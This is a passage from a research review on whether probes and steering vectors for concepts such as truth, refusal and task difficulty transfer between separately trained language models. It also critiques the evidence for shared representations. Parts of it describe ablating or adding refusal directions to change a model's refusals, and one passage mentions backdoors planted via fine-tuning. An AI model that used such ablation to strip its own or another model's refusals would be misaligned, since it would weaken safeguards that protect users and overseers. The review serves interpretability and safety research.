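The choice of anchors also affects transfer. When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with unlabelled texts like those in each task, the AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.81 to 0.86. They also compared the rotation with a simpler method, which scores each anchor with the source probe and trains a new probe in the target to predict the scores. With SQuAD anchors, the simpler method reached 0.85 across the four tasks, and the rotation reached 0.88. With anchors from the tasks, both reached 0.90.

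The simpler method is close to rediscovery using labels from the source model. Anchors that contain the concept can therefore produce a better monitor but weaker evidence that the two models' spaces correspond.

### Correcting the angle for noise

A low cosine between transferred and native directions does not always mean that the models differ. Each direction is estimated from a limited number of examples, so even two estimates from the same model differ. Alpman and Altun corrected for this by splitting the training examples in half and finding a direction from each half in both models.

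Let c be the average cosine between a transferred direction from one half and a native direction from the other. Let a be the cosine between the two halves' directions in the source model, and b the same for the target. The corrected agreement is

c / √(ab).

For example, if c is 0.4 and a and b are both 0.8, the corrected agreement is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904 to estimate how strongly two traits are related when the tests for both are unreliable.

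A second correction accounts for the limited number of anchors. A rotation fitted on 600 centred activations covers at most 599 dimensions and loses any part of a direction outside them. Alpman and Altun estimated the highest agreement possible with that loss and divided the agreement by it. A final value of 1 would mean that noise and missing dimensions explained all the disagreement.

| Task | Cosine between halves, same model | Loss outside the anchors' dimensions | Corrected agreement | Retention |
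|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic requests | 0.97 | 10.5% | 0.63 | 99.5% |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 15.9% | 0.51 | 98.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.95 | 18.3% | 0.37 | 85.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.78 | 30.4% | 0.21 | 94.6% |

All four values are well below 1, so the models' directions differ by more than noise, at least under this map. Some of the mismatch is specific to each source model. Averaging probes transferred from several model families raised the corrected agreement by 0.07 to 0.13 and closed 38 to 46% of the remaining gap in AUROC on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500.

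The table also shows that closer agreement between directions does not reliably mean that the transferred probe keeps more of the native probe's performance. The MATH-500 directions agree less than the TruthfulQA ones, but the transferred MATH-500 probe keeps more of the native probe's performance than the transferred TruthfulQA probe does.

### Equal performance from different directions

Before correction, the cosine between transferred and native probes on MATH-500 was only about 0.13. That is well above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But the probes were still about 83° apart, and projecting one onto the other keeps less than 2% of its squared length. The transferred probe nevertheless kept about 95% of the native probe's above-chance performance.

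This is possible if the target model contains more than one signal of the same quality. Suppose the average hard problem differs from the average easy one by (3, 0.4). Within each group, activations vary independently along the two coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.4. Each coordinate alone then separates the groups by one standard deviation.

| | Native direction (3,0.4) | Transferred direction (0,1) |
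|---|---|---|
| Distance between group averages, in standard deviations | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The cosine between the two directions is 0.13. The difference in means points almost entirely along the first coordinate because its values are larger, while the transferred probe uses only the second. The two directions perform equally well but make different mistakes because the noise in the two coordinates is unrelated.

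The two directions could have completely different effects as steering vectors. If the target's later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the transferred vector does nothing, despite its almost perfect retention as a probe. Alpman and Altun's results don't show whether this happens in their models, because they tested the directions only as probes. Their preliminary attempts to write transferred vectors into the target model failed the criteria they had set in advance.

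The two MATH-500 probes may also be relying on different features that correlate with difficulty, such as a problem's topic or notation. Length alone predicted difficulty with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63, even though the researchers had matched the hard and easy problems to within 15% in length. It would be useful to check whether the two probes get the same problems wrong. If they do, they are probably detecting the same property despite the low cosine similarity.

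For MATH-500, the evidence supports only part of claim 3, that the directions in the two models correspond. The direction mapped from the source can be used to read difficulty in the target, but it is far from the target's native direction. Retention alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Ten contrasts in anchor coordinates

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used relative coordinates to compare separately found directions without fitting a map. They described each direction by its cosines with the activations on 300 anchor prompts, after subtracting the average anchor activation.

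They used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, they computed the difference in means for ten contrasts, with 100 texts on each side. The average cosine between different models' directions for the same contrast was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between those four and Gemma. The table shows their average results for each contrast.

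| Contrast | Texts compared | Among the four | With Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Maths word problems and non-maths exam questions | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests from one dataset | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments and news articles | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Emotion | Angry and joyful texts from one dataset | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic and other texts from one dataset | 0.85 | 0.12 |
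| Factual | Exam questions and opinion surveys | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative reviews from one dataset | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Racial bias | Biased and unbiased items from one dataset | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias | Biased and unbiased items from one dataset | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Science | Science questions and non-science exam questions | 0.57 | −0.08 |

Four of the contrasts pair texts from different datasets, which affects what their directions represent. A news article differs from a toxic comment in topic, length and style, so the 0.90 for toxicity may mostly show that the four models distinguish journalism from internet comments in the same way. The figures for refusal and emotion are better evidence about the concepts named. Mixing datasets doesn't seem to have inflated the overall average, since the mean is 0.81 for the four contrasts that do so and 0.78 for the six that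 use a single dataset.

The choice of layers is a more direct problem for the 0.79 figure. For each model, Kim and Han tried seven depths and chose the one that maximised agreement between families, the same quantity they then reported. Some of the agreement is therefore likely to be luck, though probably not much, because the similarity was stable over a wide range of middle layers. A separate test, which applied probes trained on four models' anchor coordinates to the fifth, worked equally well with the same relative depth in every model. Choosing layers on five of the contrasts and measuring agreement on the other five would remove the problem.

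Anchor coordinates can also make directions look more alike than they are. Suppose the anchors vary ten times as much along a model's first coordinate as along its second. The directions (1,1) and (1,−1) are perpendicular in the model, but in anchor coordinates their cosine is 0.98, the same as between (10,1) and (10,−1). The gap between the 0.79 and the much lower cosines found by Alpman and Altun therefore doesn't show that the studies' results conflict about how similar the models are. A better baseline would be the average cosine between different contrasts in the same anchor coordinates.

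The same caution applies to Gemma's low cosines. If a few coordinates with very large values dominate its activations, they will also dominate the anchor coordinates and could hide a correspondence. Other results in the study suggest that Gemma has more in common with the other models than a cosine of 0.19 would indicate. Probes trained on the other four models had an AUROC of 0.97 in Gemma for mathematics, 0.93 for toxicity and 0.83 for the factual contrast, where the cosine was negative. Probes trained on Gemma alone had an average AUROC of 0.92 in Mistral, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for probes from Llama, Qwen or Phi.

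Kim and Han also compared the two directions' effects. They averaged each contrast's direction over Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, converted the average into a vector for Mistral and steered Mistral with it. The table shows how much each score changed between the strongest steering against the direction and the strongest along it. The refusal score is the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe.

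| Test | Native vector | Transferred vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, same dataset | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 1.17 | 0.53 | −0.12 |

The transferred vectors clearly do better than random ones. Their effect is close to the native vector's for refusal, and about half as large as the native vector's for sentiment and emotion. The refusal result is less surprising given that the vector for Mistral is a weighted sum of Mistral's own activations on the anchors. Each anchor's weight depends on how well it matches the direction in the source models.

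Of the 300 anchors, 80 came from safety test sets. Harmful anchors will tend to get positive weights and harmless ones lower or negative weights, so the weighted sum resembles a difference in means computed in Mistral using labels from the source models. The same ambiguity arose with the task-specific anchors above. Repeating the experiment without harmful requests among the anchors would show how much of the effect depends on them.

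### One dictionary for four models

A single direction shows only a small part of what models share. *SharedSAE*, by Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), trains one sparse autoencoder on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. Every feature therefore has a direction in each model, which gives thousands of matched sets.

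The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate ones. Its feature strengths were also much more correlated across models than those of separately trained dictionaries whose features the researchers paired afterwards. But the training encourages this agreement. In about half of the training steps, all four models jointly determine which features are active, and in the rest, one randomly chosen model determines this for all four. Each model's features must reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. So the result shows that a common description is possible, but it doesn't show that each model would arrive at it independently.

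A stronger test is to freeze the dictionary and attach a model that wasn't used to train it. Ognev and colleagues held out each of the four models in turn and trained only a new encoder and decoder for it. The frozen dictionary then explained 97 to 99% as much variance as a dictionary trained for that model. The new encoder and decoder are still flexible, and they learn from the features that the original models select, so this is closer to fitting a map than to finding the features afresh.

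Ognev and colleagues also found that features were more alike across models in what they responded to than in how they affected the output. Descriptions written for a feature in one model usually fitted it in the others, and scores for how clearly a description fitted had a correlation of about 0.9 across models. Scores for each feature's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48. They conclude that the features' functions are only partly aligned. Similarly, in Sadeghi and Becker's results, transferred probes kept more of their performance than transferred steering vectors did.

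### Differences between concepts, and between contexts

A difference in means is one kind of displacement between points in activation space. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well displacements in general agree across 19 language models and 25 vision models. They reduced each model's activations to a common number of dimensions, rescaled them to have equal variance in every dimension, and fitted one rotation for each pair of models. They then tested each rotation on concepts left out of the fit.

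The displacement from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, had an average cosine of 0.91 between language models. It was 0.73 for displacements between individual captions, and 0.49 for concept displacements compared between a language model and a vision model. It was close to zero for untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training.

The positions of the concepts themselves agreed much less, with a cosine of 0.36 between language models. Shang and colleagues infer that models share directions more than locations. However, part of the gap comes from the measurement, because they added each model's overall average back before comparing positions. These averages may differ between models, but they cancel out when one position is subtracted from another to get a displacement.

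The 0.91 is encouraging for directions such as truth and refusal, but it may not hold for them, because it is an average over everyday categories, calculated after discarding the dimensions in which activations vary least. Alpman and Altun also tried equalising variance before the rotation, but their probes transferred worse than with a plain rotation.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied a different kind of displacement. They gave 23 base models about 1,000 words, first in a neutral prompt and then in prompts that drew attention to a particular aspect of each word, such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They measured how each word's activation moved from the neutral prompt to the others.

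The most common direction of change accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. Adding one steering vector to every word can therefore only approximate the effect of a change of context.

The pattern of these movements was still partly shared. To predict how "puppy" moves in a target model, for example, Hu and colleagues would average how other words move in that model, giving more weight to words that moved more like "puppy" in a source model. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, predictions for held-out words in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models were clearly better than chance, while predictions with shuffled weights were not.

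This method doesn't need a map, but it needs the target's own movements for most of the words. It shows that words that respond to context in similar ways in one model also do so in the other. This could be true even if no single direction in one model corresponded to a direction in the other.

### Similarity between whole spaces

The usual evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes from the broadest comparisons, which don't involve particular concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of the models had inflated many of the scores from these comparisons.

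A model's width can inflate measured similarity. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities that two models assign to each pair of texts. For two sets of pure noise, each with d independent coordinates and n texts, standard linear CKA is about d/(d + n). With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, that is 0.80, although the two sets have nothing in common. Real activations are spread less evenly across directions than noise, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width.

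A model's depth can also inflate the score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score. Kim and Han's choice of layers carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts in one model, so that its activations no longer matched the other's text by text, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in CKA and other global measures disappeared. The models still converged on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances to those neighbours.

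Width affects measures of shared neighbours less because their chance level doesn't depend on it. If we compare each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items, unrelated models will share about 1% of those neighbours, however wide the models are.

In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that the local and global measures differed in more than scale. The local measure depended only on which items are related, while the global ones also depended on numerical similarities or distances. You and colleagues therefore built a global measure that also compares only which items are linked. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared.

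With the same correction for chance, this overlap remained and generally increased with the models' capability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related at both scales, and much less on the distances between them. But the new measure isn't fully independent of the local one. If no distances are tied, the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours.

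The distance tests also vary greatly in strictness. A shared link counts fully if its length is the same in both models after rescaling, and counts less as the lengths diverge. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 in the most lenient setting but less than 0.0001 in the middle one. The weaker convergence under strict settings therefore shows that exact distances differ between models, but they could still be approximately the same.

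### What similar spaces imply for one direction

Similarity between two models' whole activation spaces makes it more likely that a map between them will work, but provides little evidence about any one concept. A similarity score mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, and a concept may depend on other directions. Two models could match almost perfectly overall and still represent truth differently. A low score isn't strong evidence against transfer either, because models that match poorly overall could still share a truth direction.

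Two models that agree about neighbours can differ in even more ways. Both might place the same requests close together, while the displacement from harmless to harmful points the same way for every topic in the first model and a different way for each topic in the second. The second model would then have no single harmfulness direction corresponding to the one in the first.

Measures of the whole space are most useful as a baseline. Alpman and Altun found that high-variance directions have closer counterparts, which suggests comparing the agreement for the truth direction with the agreement for other directions along which activations vary equally. If agreement is no better for the truth direction, its successful transfer may just reflect the models' general similarity. Much better agreement would be evidence that the models share this direction in particular.

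## Why the two kinds of evidence are confused

The procedures for rediscovery and transfer are easy to tell apart. The two kinds of evidence are confused because researchers use "transfer" and "universal" for several different things, and because they can use the same behavioural test to score both native and transferred directions.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
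|---|---|---|
| The dataset | The model | A truth probe trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish translations |
| The language | The model | A refusal direction found with English prompts and used on German ones |
| The model, to a descendant | The pretraining run and, roughly, the axes | A truth probe copied from a base model into its chat version |
| The model, to a separately trained one | Neither the weights nor the axes | A probe moved from Llama to Qwen through a fitted map |

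Only the last row tests whether separately trained models represent a concept in corresponding ways.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses "source" and "target" for datasets, and "anchors" for something its method learns from a dataset, not for texts run through two models. Anchors learned from one part of a benchmark kept 98 to 99% of the usual AUROC on another part. A reader who sees only that figure could mistake it for retention between two models.

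*PRISM* (2026) covers three kinds of transfer under one heading. It uses labels from a compressed copy of a model to guide interventions in the original, tests in one language a direction found in another, and uses a fitted map to carry directions between models of different sizes. The paper distinguishes the three and notes that a direction "cannot simply be copied" between models with different coordinates.

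Two languages in one model can come to share axes because the same weights process both. Even then, the sharing can depend on training sentences that mix the languages, as Doshi and colleagues found. Separately trained models have no such sentences to align them.

### What "universal" refers to

"Universal" in the title *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refers to languages within each model. The researchers translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English, and found refusal directions separately in models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In each model, removing the English direction also reduced refusals in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had similar effects in the three models where the researchers tested them.

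This is good evidence that each model uses much the same direction for refusal in many languages. But Wang and colleagues did not move a vector from one model to another. They transferred directions between languages within each model and rediscovered a refusal direction in each model separately. Someone who read only their statement that "instruction-tuned models consistently learn a universal refusal direction" might think that the models shared one direction.

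Even within one model, a refusal direction found in one language does not always work in another. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and called universality "graded rather than binary". The model already answered 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. After the direction found with Bashkir prompts was removed, the model still refused about 94% of harmful English requests, almost the same as before.

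Yet adding the English direction raised refusals from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. So the model responds to a refusal direction in these languages, even though the recipe didn't find an effective one from Bashkir or Tajik prompts. Mismatched coordinates can't explain this difference, because both results come from the same model.

*Truth is Universal* uses "universal" for a structure that its authors found separately in several models. One of them wrote in a comment on *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* that the truth representation is "also universal and can be found in multiple LLMs".

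A forum post by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues on universal representations of backdoors relies on learned maps instead. They worked with two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen. They fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same data to give them the same backdoor, and trained the maps on that data too. They describe the models' representations as "weakly isomorphic". An isomorphism has to work in both directions, but when they inverted one of their linear maps, the inverse usually failed.

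### From "the method works everywhere" to "the models contain the same thing"

In an early version of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler write that finding the same two-dimensional structure in different model families "supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis". The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the weaker assumption that each model represents truth and negation in its own way. The result therefore provides little support for the hypothesis.

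Successfully rebuilding a tool in 13 models makes success in a fourteenth more likely, but it doesn't show that the 14 directions correspond. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) understates this evidence when it says that if researchers rebuild a tool for every model, "a finding about one model's internals provides no evidence about any other".

The phrase "the refusal direction" makes this mistake easier because it sounds like one direction, though it refers to a different one in each model. Arditi and colleagues say clearly that "for each model, we find a single direction". But they also write that refusal is mediated by "a one-dimensional subspace, across 13" chat models, which readers could take to mean one subspace common to all of them. They found 13 vectors, one per model, in activation spaces that don't share coordinates.

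### From "this vector works there" to "that model would have arrived at it by itself"

A transferred vector can work in a target model that did not develop a matching representation independently. The target may have inherited the representation from a model that both it and the source were trained from, or learned it from the same fine-tuning data. The map between the two models may also have constructed the target's direction from the anchor texts.

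The last possibility complicates the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who transferred refusal directions among 11 chat models from five families. They measured retention, which they call recovery, by how much each vector increased refusals of harmless prompts. With maps fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the anchors raised it to 102%. Recovery with random vectors was at most 1%.

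The extra prompts used to get the 102% contain the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so a map that fits them well can learn where the target puts that contrast. The 102% is therefore not necessarily the better evidence of a shared representation. When the researchers used the same 32 prompts to compute a direction directly in each target, it recovered 97%. They conclude that successful transfer of refusal "shows that the mechanism corresponds", but the prompts could produce much of the score without any correspondence beyond the two categories.

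The 54% may also understate the correspondence. If ordinary questions hardly vary in harmfulness, ridge regression shrinks that part of the source direction. Armstrong and colleagues measure the loss with a coverage score, c, which is the share of the direction's length that survives. They prove that the angle θ between the expected transferred direction and the native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

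where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, c was 0.88 with the ordinary questions and 0.995 with the task prompts added. With κ = 1, the largest possible angle falls from about 28° to about 6°.

The proof assumes that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus noise, so it can explain why a map would fail between models that correspond, but it can't show that they do correspond. A useful test would be to fit the map after pairing each prompt in the source with a different prompt from the same category, harmful or harmless, in the target. If recovery stayed near 100%, the score would depend only on the categories.

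### Identical scores from different experiments

Recovery compares what two vectors do to a model's behaviour. It doesn't account for the angle between them or how the researchers obtained the transferred one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, likewise compare native and transferred vectors on the same scales. The table shows some of their results for steering Llama 2 7B. The survival instinct score is the average probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait, and the happiness score is another model's rating of the replies.

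| Vector | Survival instinct | Happiness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 5.6 |
| Native | 60.0% | 8.5 |
| From Qwen2, map fitted on texts about the same concept | 60.0% | 9.2 |
| From Qwen2, map fitted on texts about another concept | 61.1% | 6.3 |

The transfer in the third row may look as successful as the rediscovery in the second only because of how the researchers fitted the map. The survival instinct vector is an average of differences between texts, and they fitted the map on those same texts by least squares, with no penalty. With fewer texts than dimensions, such a map can reproduce the target's own vector.

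The last row is more informative. The survival instinct vector still works with a map fitted on another concept, although both sets of texts are multiple-choice questions, which may help it transfer. The happiness vector has only about a quarter of the native vector's effect.

### The Platonic hypothesis as premise and conclusion

Huang and colleagues cite the Platonic representation hypothesis as a reason to ask whether steering vectors transfer. They find that the vectors do transfer and conclude that there is "a fundamental universality in how LLMs represent concepts". Shang and colleagues reason in the other direction, suggesting that the shared geometry they measured "helps explain why such transfer techniques work".

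Either inference can be reasonable. A hypothesis gains support when it makes a risky prediction that turns out to be right. But the prediction isn't very risky if the map could have produced the success, or if researchers would blame any failure on the map. It would also be circular to treat successful transfer as evidence of shared geometry and then cite that geometry as independent evidence that transfer should work.

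### Researchers who draw the distinction

Some researchers state these limits themselves. Sadeghi and Becker don't take a successful transfer as proof that two models have identical representations. Ognev and colleagues treat the Platonic hypothesis as "background rather than a premise" and claim only that the models they tested can share a dictionary. Armstrong and colleagues make a broader claim but qualify it, describing convergence as "agreement within the regions a map has seen".

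Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, provide the most useful controls. In their system, a large model reads a question, and linear maps add its activations to those of a smaller model, which writes the answer. They train only the maps, by rewarding correct answers. They then check whether the smaller model could have improved without useful information from the larger one, using four controls:

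- They send the same activations for every question.
- They send activations from an unrelated question.
- They train maps that feed the smaller model its own activations.
- They train the smaller model directly.

On chemistry questions, the full system did much better than all four controls. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every control did about as well as the full system, so the large improvement there isn't evidence of useful communication. Shen and colleagues cite the Platonic hypothesis as motivation, but treat the maps' ability to transfer useful information as "an empirical question".

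### When an engineer can ignore the distinction

An engineer who needs a monitor for a new model may care only whether it works. Alpman and Altun say that if the original labelled texts are available, training a new probe is "inexpensive and usually preferable". Transfer is for cases where the texts have been deleted, are private or belong to another company.

A transferred probe can be useful even if it provides little evidence about convergence. In one test, Alpman and Altun used 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. The transferred probes flagged none of them, while two ordinary text classifiers wrongly flagged 22% and 43%.

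An engineer with no labelled examples can't check how often the probe is right in the new model. They have to rely on results from other models and tasks, so they need to know why transfer worked there. For example, a probe for sycophancy may fail because the two models behave differently, even if the map between them is good.

### Questions to ask

These questions help to interpret a claim that models share a direction:

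1. Did the researchers move a direction between models, or did they run the same recipe in each?
2. Do the models have a common ancestor, or did they learn the behaviour from the same fine-tuning data?
3. If there was a map, did its anchor texts contain the contrast that the researchers wanted to transfer?
4. How does the transferred direction compare with the native one, both in performance and in angle?
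5. Could a random vector, a map fitted on mismatched texts or extra training of the target have done as well?
6. Does "universal" refer to datasets, languages or models, and which ones did the researchers test?
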